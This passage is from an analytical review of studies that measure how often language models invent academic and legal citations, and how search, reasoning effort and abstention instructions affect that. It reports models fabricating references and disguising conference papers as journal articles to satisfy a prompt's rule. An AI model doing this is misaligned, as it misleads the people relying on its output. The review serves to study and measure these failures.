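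Naser also tested whether models invent references when nobody asks for them. In 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't request citations, his program found no invented references, and he concluded that requests for citations cause the fabrication. However, the instructions for this condition told the models "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". The result therefore shows that all ten models can follow that instruction, but not what they do in the ordinary case, when a prompt doesn't mention references. In Naboulsi's experiment, about a third of the answers from finished chat models contained a fabricated citation, though the prompts hadn't asked for one.

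Naser suggests checking references without a database by asking the same model three times and keeping only those that recur. Of the references that appeared at least twice, 88.9% were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. Of the titles that three or more models gave, 95.6% were real, compared with 16.5% of those that only one gave. The supplied lists probably inflate these numbers too, since several models choosing from one list will often pick the same real papers. But the idea is sound, because Xu and colleagues, who didn't give the models lists, also found that real references recur more often than invented ones.

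Their prompts had some of this problem too, though, because they included example papers. In one field, Grok 4 made up new titles by combining parts of the example titles. In some other fields, the real paper that the models gave most often was obscure, such as one on "green traffic engineering" for satellite networks. The models most likely copied that paper from the examples, because few would be expected to remember it.

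### ChatGPT-5 with search available

Rates of invented references can look much lower when a chatbot runs with its normal settings, which is how doctors and students mostly use it. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons into questions about hip fractures, rotator cuff injuries, hip dysplasia in children and cancer in the thigh bone. In February and March 2026, five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 and asked for references. They received 350 answers with 2,736 references.

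ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of the references, or 7.13%. Only 1,350 (49.34%) were correct in all seven details the students checked, and 28 of the 350 answers had a fully correct reference list. The PubMed number was wrong in 37% of the references, the title in 31% and the page numbers in 27%.

The 7.13% is not a closed-book rate, because the students used paid accounts in which ChatGPT could search the web on its own. They didn't control or record whether it searched, and they couldn't see the exact model version. The high error rate for PubMed numbers suggests that ChatGPT often didn't copy its references from PubMed. Some numbers were off by only a digit or two, which looks more like imperfect recall. ChatGPT may have searched for some answers and not for others.

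The counting rule also differs from those in the closed-book tests. Bernstein and colleagues counted a study as fabricated if it was missing from PubMed, so a few of the 195 may be real works that PubMed doesn't index. They also counted a title as wrong if it had any discrepancy. Each student checked only the answers from their own account, and nobody else checked for mistakes.

An earlier test had found that GPT-4o mini fabricated 7.9% of 2,556 references about hip fractures, 0.8 percentage points more than ChatGPT-5 did. We can't tell from this comparison how much progress, if any, two years of development brought, because the earlier researchers used different prompts, accounts and browsing conditions, and only one of the four guidelines. Even if everything else had been identical, a gap this small between samples of this size could easily be chance (p is about 0.3). Bernstein and colleagues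 also warn against reading it as evidence that ChatGPT-5 did better.

Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o-mini, without search, invented references for 83.4% of the biomedical passages, more than ten times the rate in the hip fracture test. The hip fracture task was certainly easier, because orthopaedic guidelines rest on well-known trials. But if search was on during part of that test, it could also account for much of the difference.

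*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports 22 fabrications among 641 references from mid-2025 models, or about 3%. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 later gave 44 references with every detail correct, but ChatGPT can search on its own, so this isn't good evidence of what the model remembers. Only four of the 44 papers were also on the human expert's list, so a bibliography without errors may still be quite different from the one a specialist would write.

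### What improved between generations

The best evidence on how model generations compare comes from OpenAI's larger models in the biomedical test, because each answered the same kind of request under the same rule. Topaz and colleagues report the share of fully correct references only for GPT-5.5. For the other models, multiplying the verifiable share by the share with correct authors gives an upper limit on that figure.

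| | Released | Fabricated | Verifiable | Authors correct, if verifiable | Correct in every field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mar 2023 | 61.2% | 24.2% | 53.9% | at most 13% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 47.1% | 29.8% | at most 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 38.1% | 44.1% | 55.8% | at most 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 36.4% | 52.3% | 59.7% | at most 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 14.5% | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |

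The fabrication rate dropped sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, stayed at about 36% to 38% for the next 19 months, and then fell by 60% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. During those 19 months, OpenAI released GPT-5 and announced large reductions in its factual errors. GPT-5.2 came out four months after that announcement and invented as many references on this test as GPT-4o had.

The plateau may not hold for other subjects, since GPT-5 made half as many errors as GPT-4o on Asai's computer science questions. Even on the biomedical passages, the models improved in one respect during those months, giving the right authors twice as often when they named a real paper.

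It's unclear what changed with GPT-5.5. It may be a larger model, have seen more of the literature, or have reasoned more by default. It gave only 414 responses, compared with 1,173 from GPT-5.2, but a drop of 22 percentage points is too big for this to matter much.

Other developers' results are more mixed. Anthropic's small model improved, with invented references falling from 53.5% of responses for Claude 3 Haiku to 32.7% for Haiku 4.5, partly because the newer model declined 14.9% of the time. Among Anthropic's larger models, the rate for answered prompts rose from 13.3% for Sonnet 4.5 to 18.6% for Opus 4.6 and 21.3% for Opus 4.8, both released in 2026. However, Sonnet and Opus are separate lines, and the difference between the two Opus models is small enough to be chance. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse than DeepSeek-R1, which is seven months older.

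All of these models came out before July 2026. The only published check of later models appears to be a blog post, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Stanford, Queen and Zou, 2026). It repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, including Walters and Wilder's, which asked for short literature reviews. Some models still fabricated citations, but GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely did.

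Queen and Zou class this finding as "expired", meaning that their fitted trend put the effect in September 2026 at a fifth of its original size or less. A fifth of GPT-3.5's 55% is 11%, so current models could still invent some references under this label. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* reports that the analysis was not peer reviewed. It also relays Maxim Topaz's warning that fabricated references in published papers have increased since 2023, probably in part because people still use older models.

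The task was also the easiest that researchers have used, and GPT-4 had already cut the rate to 18% in 2023. If the new models ran without search, "rarely" is real progress on familiar subjects. It doesn't show how they would do on narrower requests, and nobody has published a test of them on the biomedical passages. Queen and Zou found that the broader problem of hallucinations in niche domains had eased but not disappeared.

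## Whether longer reasoning, prompts and refusals reduce fabrication

Experiments that keep the model the same and change only a setting or an instruction give better evidence of whether reasoning itself prevents invented references than comparisons between different models, which can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences.

### GPT-5.5 at low and high reasoning effort

*Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026) compares the references GPT-5.5 gave without search at low and high reasoning effort, with everything else unchanged. The model received the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 1,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021. It was asked for 20 relevant references per paper, once at each effort level.

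A program then searched four databases, including OpenAlex and Crossref, for each reference. It labelled a reference "verified" if it found a record with nearly the same title (a similarity of at least 0.90), roughly the same authors and the same surname for the first author. It labelled weaker matches "possible" and the rest "unresolved". Separately, it compared the details of each reference with those of the closest record.

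| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Correct metadata | 61.5% | 71.7% |

With high effort, the verified share rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 7.3), so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It rose in every field of research, by 1.8 to 12.0 points. In a list of 20 references, the average number that were unresolved fell from about 2.5 to 1.4. The share with correct metadata rose by 10 points, more than the verified share did, so high effort seems to have improved the details of real references too.

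An unresolved reference may still be real. If GPT-5.5 gives only the first 40 characters of an 80-character title, and all 40 match, the similarity is still only 2 × 40 / (40 + 80), or 0.67, so the program marks a real paper as unresolved. Books and reports that the databases cover poorly can also be marked unresolved. Zhao and colleagues checked some of their own unresolved references by hand and found both real and invented papers. The fabrication rate at high effort could therefore be well below 6.8%. It could also be higher, if many of the "possible" matches are invented papers whose titles resemble real ones.

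### Better memory or safer choices

GPT-5.5 gave all 20 references every time except once, when it stopped at six, and 1,295 more of its references were verified at high effort. If longer reasoning couldn't recover forgotten papers, it should mainly have produced more abstentions instead.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 was more selective about which references it gave. When asked for any 20 relevant papers, a model can replace one it recalls only partly with one it recalls well. The share of verified references then rises even though the model recalls nothing new. Mobini and colleagues accept that part of the gain may reflect a shift towards more highly cited or better indexed papers.

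There are some signs of such a shift. Only 7,334 references, about 37% of each list, appeared at both effort levels, although two runs at the same level would also differ. At high effort, GPT-5.5 also more often mentioned looking for seminal works in its reasoning summaries. However, the paper doesn't compare the citation counts of the references in the two lists, which would be more direct evidence. A better test would ask for one particular reference at both levels, so that the model couldn't swap it for a famous one.

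If substitution explains most of the gain, high effort is still useful to a student who needs sound background reading. A specialist may get a list with fewer invented references but also fewer of the obscure papers she wanted.

The summaries also partly show what the model did with the extra effort. Their median length rose from 74 to 248 words. Mobini and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score each summary from 1 to 5 on four habits: admitting uncertainty, checking that papers exist, checking their details and checking that they don't postdate the original paper. High-effort summaries scored higher on all four. But among lists written at the same effort level, those with more cautious summaries did not consistently have more verified references.

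A summary that mentions checking whether the papers exist is therefore poor evidence that they do. Without search, the model can only check them against its own memory. Caution may still help, because a difficult subject may lead to both more caution and worse references, which would hide any benefit. The summaries also cover whole lists of references and may leave out much of the reasoning behind each one.

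### Any twenty papers or one missing reference

GPT-5.5 looks better in this experiment than on Topaz and colleagues' biomedical passages, where about three quarters of its references were verifiable. The freedom to choose probably explains some of the difference. Naser cites a similar pattern in economics, where GPT-3.5's references became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

The scoring rules probably explain much of the difference, though, because Mobini and colleagues didn't require a working identifier. If we also count references with a real title but no working identifier, GPT-5.5 named a real paper in about 85% of its biomedical responses, the same as the verified share here at high effort.

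Surprisingly, the easier task didn't produce a clearer advantage. This may be partly because Topaz and colleagues reviewed close matches by hand and rescued some real papers that a program would have missed. They also don't say how much reasoning effort GPT-5.5 used, so we can't tell from the two studies how much harder it is to supply a particular reference.

### Reasoning under a rule that the model can't satisfy

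More reasoning can also make a model follow instructions more closely, which is a problem when it can't follow them truthfully. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. He ran both models with reasoning on and with it off, or as close to off as Gemini allows. The request was deliberately hard to meet, because most of the famous papers on these topics appeared at conferences rather than in journals. The prompt also told the models to fill in every field, including volume and pages, which left them no way to decline.

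Without reasoning, about 75% of GPT-5.2's references and 66% of Gemini's broke the rule because they were real papers that had not appeared in a journal. With reasoning, those shares fell to 13% and 26%. But the models more often presented conference papers as journal articles, for instance by attributing a paper from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, to an IEEE journal. They also invented more papers. With reasoning, the misattributed papers made up 11% to 13% of references, and wholly invented papers another 11% to 12%.

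Niimi also scored each reference's accuracy from zero to two, as in his earlier study of GPT-4.1. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average slightly, from 1.48 to 1.56, but lowered Gemini's from 1.57 to 1.37. It therefore had no consistent effect on accuracy, although it increased obedience in both models.

I would rather receive a correctly cited conference paper than one disguised to fit the rule, and most readers would probably agree, because anyone can see that the undisguised paper breaks the rule. The results are compatible with GPT-5.5's improvement at high effort, because Mobini and colleagues set no rules about dates or types of publication. Their model could therefore use the extra reasoning to choose papers it knew instead of changing their details to fit.

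### Date limits and other instructions

Ordinary instructions can greatly increase fabrication without any change in reasoning. Zhao and colleagues checked 17,443 references in a test of five prompts. One was a plain request, one set a date window, and one asked for a broader survey. Another told the models not to claim access to memorised training documents, as some commercial writing assistants do. The last combined all three constraints.

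| References with a real record found | Plain request | Date window | Survey | No claims about training documents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

No model scored above 47.5% under any instructions. The scores are probably somewhat too low, because the program left 36% to 61% of the references unresolved. If those references split the same way as the sample that people checked, the best score would be about 52%, and the instructions would still change the scores in the same direction.

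The date window did the most harm of any single constraint. All the windows ended in 2025, and GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its training data can't have included the newest papers it was asked to cite. GPT-4o could have stated this limit, but the models kept supplying about five references per question. With the date window, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that the program labelled fabricated rose from 15.7% to 34.7%. This matters in practice because people often ask for recent papers. Mobini and colleagues' starting papers were from 2021 or earlier and their prompt had no date limit, so GPT-5.5 could cite decades of well-known literature.

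The instruction about training documents had much smaller effects, and those for Claude Sonnet and Qwen could be due to chance. The models also left out more DOIs under this instruction, which made it harder for the program to find the right record, so some of the decline may not reflect worse references.

Zhao and colleagues used only one wording for each instruction, and all four models are now old. A newer model should do better on any period its training data covers. It will still have the same problem with papers published after that data ends, unless it searches or declines to answer.

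### Telling a model not to guess

In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested whether models fabricate fewer citations when told not to guess. They turned real American court opinions into questions a lawyer might ask, such as which precedents would help a passenger in New Jersey challenge a warrantless car search. The models had to list the cases the court had cited, without using search. In a second round, the prompt added, "If you are not certain about the exact legal citation, do not guess", and told the models to say that they could not verify the citation and explain the legal issue instead.

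Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on three small open models, with 9,798 questions in each round. They called an answer misleading if it named at least one case but scored 40 or less out of 100 against the court's own list. The instruction reduced misleading answers from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 89.8% to 69.9% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98.3% for Mistral-7B. The instruction conflicted with the original prompts, which asked the models to list the relevant cases directly.

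None of the models gave more correct citations. In both rounds, almost every answer was either misleading or an abstention, so misleading answers fell only because abstentions rose. Llama, for example, abstained on 37.3% of the questions and gave misleading answers to the other 62.7%. An answer that names a real and relevant case still counts as misleading if the court did not cite it, so these rates don't measure fabrication alone.

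The instruction did no harm here because the models rarely answered correctly without it. Even Qwen, the best of the three, got only 0.1% of the questions right. The experiment therefore shows that some small models will abstain when told to, but not that they abstain at the right moments. A stronger model has more correct answers to lose, as Claude Opus 4.8's refusals on the biomedical passages showed.

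Just permitting a model to abstain may achieve even less. Naboulsi added a line allowing it, but the open models still almost never abstained. In a study of frontier models on science problems, which Naboulsi cites as a contrast, more elaborate instructions raised abstentions from 0% to 27.3%. Naboulsi suggests that the results differ because of the kind of model.

### What caution costs

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both sides of the trade-off by testing whether models can tell when the right answer is missing. American judges often follow a citation with a short note stating the cited case's holding, or what the court decided. Demir took 5,314 passages with this note removed and, for each one, gave the models five possible holdings and the option "none". In 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was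 the right answer.

The models chose from a list rather than writing citations from memory, so their mistakes resemble unsupported citations more than invented cases. But the test covers whether a model uses the nearest available authority or admits that nothing fits, a decision that also matters in drafting a brief.

| | Picked a holding when none was right | Said "none" when a holding was right |
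|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It made the fewest wrong picks of the ten models in the main comparison, but it also rejected about a quarter of the right answers. The rate of wrong picks can be misleading by itself. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B, which Demir tested separately, picked a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the passages without a right one, but it also answered "none" for 58.1% of the passages that had one.

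Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only when a second decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, chose the same option, leaving the rest for a person to review. Wrong holdings fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. For every 100 passages, the check therefore prevents 9.0 wrong citations but adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews. It is worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review (9.7/9.0), which is surely true for anything a lawyer will file in court.

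The text-writing models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results don't show whether longer reasoning would have helped. There is some reason to doubt it, since AbstentionBench, which Demir cites, tested models across twenty datasets and found that training them to reason can make them worse at abstaining. This fits the argument that models learn to guess when tests give no credit for "I don't know".

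### Asking the model about its own references

It might be possible to keep the real references and remove only the invented ones by questioning the model afterwards. Steven Schwartz tried asking directly about *Varghese*, and it failed. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, also asked indirect questions and compared the answers. For example, one could ask in several new conversations who wrote a paper. The names should be the same each time if the model learned about the paper in training, but will probably differ if it made the paper up.

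Mobini and colleagues report that such questions can identify some invented references without an outside source. Like Naboulsi's classifier experiment, this result suggests that models hold some of the information they would need to abstain.

The method misses any invention that the model repeats consistently, a limitation Niimi notes for consistency checks in general. It would also reject real papers whose authors the model can't recall. For example, a strict check on authors could discard most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good references, because that model usually got some coauthors wrong in the biomedical test. For a single bibliography, looking up the titles in a free index is quicker and safer.

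### Search on and off

Search addresses the underlying problem, because the model no longer has to produce the reference from memory. *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions each of ChatGPT and Gemini on 25 topics from ear, nose and throat guidelines. It repeated the requests on three consecutive days and checked 1,947 references. The test included ChatGPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search.

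With search, 51% of ChatGPT-4.1's references and 41% of Gemini's were accurate, apart from the occasional missing DOI. Both did better than all four versions without search, but these are still poor results for guidelines with at least 100 citations. Some DOIs were wrong only in the last digit and so led to a different paper. Other references had extra authors, apparently taken from other works listed on the same web page, so search can introduce errors of its own. The chatbots still invented some references outright, although the published ranges of 1% to 22% for ChatGPT and 0% to 26% for Gemini combine versions with and without search.

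Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) set an easier task in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and at least the first author of 931 real papers, and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a bibliography format many scientists use. All three models could search and did so for 97.4% of the requests, but only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field.

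| Correct, with search available | Popular papers | Little-cited papers | Papers from 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

Rao and Callison-Burch take the gap between popular and recent papers as evidence that models rely heavily on memory even when they search. They may be right, but new papers are also harder to find online. GPT-5 did worse on artificial intelligence papers from 2026 than on those from 2025, and memory can't explain that difference because the model's knowledge ends before either year. The study didn't test the models with search switched off, so it doesn't measure how much search helped.

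Most of the errors were omissions. Across all the entries, 10.1% of the fields were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from a different paper. Author lists had more errors than the main figures show, because the main scoring checked only the first author's surname. The share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6% when Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames.

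In a second step, ordinary software fetched the official record and the model corrected its entry to match. This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the corrections rarely made a correct detail wrong.

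## Case citations across model generations

A person who drafts a court filing in the free version of ChatGPT has no software that fetches the official record and corrects the citations, and usually doesn't choose the model. Liu and colleagues gave the same prompts to the free version's default models from late 2023 to late 2025, so their results are the closest thing to a trend line for invented court cases.

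### Eight default models and 92 prompts

Liu and colleagues list the exact model versions in a chart: two of GPT-3.5 (from November 2023 and January 2024), four of GPT-4o, GPT-5 from August 2025 and GPT-5.1 from November 2025. Both GPT-3.5 versions came out months after the sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, so neither is the one Steven Schwartz used.

To write the prompts, the researchers collected real filings that contained AI-generated hallucinations and, for each one, wrote a request that could have produced it. One prompt is a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation that a woman be required to pay the court's fees. It includes an instruction to cite relevant cases, along with the facts that she has no income of her own and shares a bank account with her husband. A second prompt is for the same kind of objection for the same woman, but now she works part-time as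 a substitute teacher. Some of the 92 prompts are therefore variations on one filing, so the set covers a narrower range of legal issues than 92 separate disputes would.

Filings that had already gone wrong may be harder to write than average. But this should mainly disadvantage the older models, which presumably wrote most of those filings, so it can't easily explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o.

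The models produced over 8,000 case citations, or about 11 per document if each model answered each prompt once. The researchers looked up each one in CourtListener and Westlaw and counted it as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name did not match.

### Worse than GPT-4o, better than GPT-3.5

GPT-3.5 hallucinated about 25% of its citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

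GPT-5.1's rate of invented cases is more than five times GPT-4o's lowest rate, but about a quarter of GPT-3.5's. In their summary for Princeton CITP, the researchers stress the first comparison and conclude that hallucination rates in free or cheap models are "likely not improving" in law. That is fair for the period since mid-2024, but over the whole two years, the rate for free users fell from about one case in four to about one in fifteen.

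The increase since GPT-4o is probably real. Liu and colleagues got a p-value of 0.001 by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data and seeing how often the difference disappears. They compared GPT-5.1 with the best older model, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the difference look more significant than it is. But multiplying the p-value by seven to account for the seven older models still gives only 0.007.

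A more serious doubt is that they don't say whether they sampled whole documents or single citations. A model that knows little about one area of law will probably invent several cases for the same document, and sampling single citations ignores this. The eight models averaged about 1,000 citations each. With that many citations, GPT-4o's rate of 1.23% would be only about 12 invented cases, so two or three bad documents could have changed it considerably.

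Topaz and colleagues' biomedical test also showed no improvement in OpenAI's main models between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 improved on that test, but it is too recent to be in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

Models invent legal citations at a much lower rate than biomedical ones, probably because a request for "relevant cases" lets a model choose the decisions it recalls best.

### Whether the models reasoned or searched

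Comparing default models is not the same as comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o don't reason before they answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 can, but programmers can set how much they reason, and can turn reasoning off entirely in GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues don't report which setting they used. The model settings in their appendix are for a different experiment, in which models checked citations instead of writing them.

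If GPT-5.1 ran without reasoning, 6.57% is the rate of an ordinary chat model and isn't evidence about reasoning. If it did reason, the result suggests that reasoning doesn't prevent invented cases, but only weakly, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 differ in many other ways. Mobini and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on academic references at several reasoning settings. Doing the same for GPT-5.1 with the 92 prompts would settle the question.

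Liu and colleagues don't say whether search was off either, but it very probably was, because their chart uses the version names from OpenAI's API, where search is off by default.

The rate for free users may have been lower, since ChatGPT could search and GPT-5 could automatically reason for longer. The eight models include no "mini" models and none of OpenAI's o-series, so the experiment can't show whether o3 and o4-mini, which often hallucinated on questions about people, also invented more court cases.

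### More citations per document

Newer models cite more cases in each document, which partly offsets their lower rate of invented citations. GPT-5.1 would have to cite about 3.8 times as many cases as GPT-3.5 to produce the same number of invented ones (25/6.57).

The share of documents with at least one invented case matters more to a judge or an opposing lawyer than the share of citations that are invented, because one invented case can be enough for a sanction. If each citation independently has a chance r of being invented, the chance that a document with 11 citations contains at least one invented case is 1 − (1 − r)¹¹.

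| | Citations hallucinated | At least one in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 96% |
| Best GPT-4o release | 1.23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 53% |

If about one citation in fifteen is invented, about half of all documents of this length will contain at least one invented citation. With 20 citations per document, the share for GPT-5.1 would be 74%.

The citations aren't independent. If GPT-5.1's invented cases all fell in documents where every citation was invented, 6.57% of documents would be affected. If no document had more than one, 72% would be (11 × 6.57%). Liu and colleagues report rates per citation, so the actual share of affected documents is unknown, but it must lie between these two figures, and clustering would put it below the 53% expected under independence.

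### Less famous cases

Some models also name better-known cases than others. Liu and colleagues measured how well known each case is by how often other documents cite it. GPT-3.5 mostly named landmark decisions, and its cases had a median of over 500 citations. The lowest median for a GPT-4o version was 105.

GPT-4o cited the least famous cases and invented the fewest, which seems to conflict with the idea that models invent references where their memory is weak. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4o remembered far more case law than GPT-3.5. Some of the difference in citation counts may also arise because only real references have them, as with Naser's medians for academic papers.

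An obscure case is often a better choice than a landmark one, because a decision from the right court on similar facts may help a litigant more than a widely cited Supreme Court case. However, Liu and colleagues point out that obscure cases are harder to verify.

To test AI citation checkers, the researchers gave several models search tools and had them look for hallucinations in excerpts from real briefs. The excerpts included 132 genuine citations that a CourtListener lookup doesn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, GPT-5 25%, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, about 11%.

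GPT-5 caught every planted non-existent case and every real citation with the wrong case name, so a model with search can detect the kind of error it makes without search. But the non-existent cases were easy to catch because they used reporter series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged were hallucinated, so a clerk who relied on it would spend much of their time on false alarms.

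### Real authorities that don't support the point

The 1.23% and 6.57% don't count real cases cited for arguments they don't support. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could wrongly answer yes and cite a real rule of appellate procedure, which would pass any check that the citation exists. The rule gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

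Older models often misstated the holdings of real cases. Liu and colleagues took 300 answers from Dahl and colleagues' study in which a model had stated the central holding of a real case, and compared them with the decisions on Westlaw. Only 42 were free of hallucination, even though they had favoured answers that the original study labelled as consistent. They didn't do the same check on the documents that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 wrote, so it's unclear how many of the real citations in those documents were useful.

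### LegalCiteBench

The drafting prompts let a model cite anything. Chen and colleagues instead asked for particular cases, using LegalCiteBench, a set of 23,646 questions based on 1,000 court opinions from the past decade. They tested 21 models without search, including two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o4-mini and gpt-5-mini. Phala, the company where two of the three researchers work, reports in *LegalCiteBench @ ICML 2026* (2026) that a workshop on AI and law at a large machine learning conference accepted the paper.

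There are five tasks:

- **Citation retrieval:** the model reads a lawyer's question of about 60 to 100 words and lists the cases that the court cited in the original opinion.
- **Citation completion:** it gets the same question with two to four of those cases filled in, and supplies the rest.
- **Error detection:** it reads a paragraph with one citation and says whether the volume, page or reporter is wrong.
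- **Case matching:** it reads an anonymised account of a real case and names the case.
- **Case verification:** it says whether a named case is the right authority for a legal principle, and corrects it if not.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and every task has a score from 0 to 100. The table shows eight of the 21 models. SaulLM-54B was specially trained on legal text.

| | Retrieval | Completion | Error detection | Case matching | Case verification | Misleading answers |
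|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 44.9 | 41.6 | 70.4 | 96.8% |
| o4-mini | 5.7 | 4.1 | 46.7 | 42.4 | 80.1 | 96.9% |
| gpt-5-mini | 1.8 | 1.7 | 55.0 | 74.0 | 88.3 | 89.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2.4 | 2.3 | 42.8 | 39.5 | 67.0 | 99.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.8 | 4.3 | 41.4 | 36.8 | 89.0 | 98.5% |
| SaulLM-54B | 3.8 | 4.1 | 75.6 | 39.2 | 82.1 | 97.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 43.4 | 39.0 | 96.1 | 98.7% |
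| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.1 | 4.5 | 58.1 | 53.4 | 90.8 | 94.6% |

No model scored as high as 7 out of 100 on retrieval or completion. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones from the same family, but training on legal text didn't help much.

### Why a score of 7 doesn't mean 93% fabrication

The retrieval score, known as F1, combines precision (P), the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list, with recall (R), the share of the court's list that the model found:

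F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the court cited 20 cases and the model lists 10, one of which the court cited. Then P is 10%, R is 5%, and the score is 2 × 0.10 × 0.05 / 0.15, or 6.7 out of 100. This is almost exactly the average score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model. The other nine cases might all be invented, or they might all be real and relevant decisions that the court did not cite, so the same score is compatible with a fabrication rate anywhere from 0% to 90%.

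A model, or a lawyer working from memory, probably could not reproduce the court's list. For the question about the New Jersey car search, the court's list has more than a dozen cases, and many other cases deal with the same subject. A real opinion also cites cases on side issues, such as the standard of review, that a short question may not mention.

The matching rule can also reject the right case. Supreme Court decisions appear in more than one reporter, so *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* can be cited as either 558 U.S. 100 or 130 S. Ct. 599. The grader compares the text of the citations, so if the court's list contains only one of the two, a model that gives the other gets no credit.

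Chen and colleagues had people examine a sample of the citations that weren't on the courts' lists and sort them into cases that don't exist, real cases with a wrong citation, real but irrelevant cases, and real cases that could be relevant. The paper doesn't include the counts, which would have given an actual fabrication rate.

The two legal studies are consistent because they measured different things. Nearly 99% of the citations from the best GPT-4o release were to real cases, while every model on LegalCiteBench recovered at most a few of the cases a judge had relied on. A litigant's brief may therefore contain no invented cases and still lack the authorities that matter most.

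### What the misleading-answer rate measures

The last column of the table comes from a second measure, which Chen and colleagues apply to retrieval, completion and case matching:

misleading-answer rate = answers that score 40 or less and name a case / all answers that score 40 or less

It was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. When models failed, they almost always named specific cases instead of responding that they didn't know.

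The word "misleading" is sometimes too harsh. If the court cited 20 cases and the model names five of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 25%. The score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or exactly 40%, so the answer counts as misleading even though all five citations are correct.

The rate also doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that named a case in 900 of 1,000 failures would have a rate of 90% and look safer than one that named a case in all ten of its failures. This matters little for retrieval and completion on LegalCiteBench, because nearly all the models fail at those nearly all the time.

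### Points for wrong answers

Chen and colleagues conclude that models verify citations better than they produce them, because they score much higher on error detection and case verification. The scoring rules account for much of this difference.

In error detection, a model gets 40 points for detecting an error without correcting it, and also 40 for reporting an error where there is none. So a model that always reported an error but never corrected one properly would score 40. One that approved every citation would get 100 points for each correct paragraph and 20 for each of the others, or 60 on average if half were correct. Sixteen of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48, and only SaulLM-54B scored above 60. Most models therefore showed little or no ability to spot a wrong volume or page from memory.

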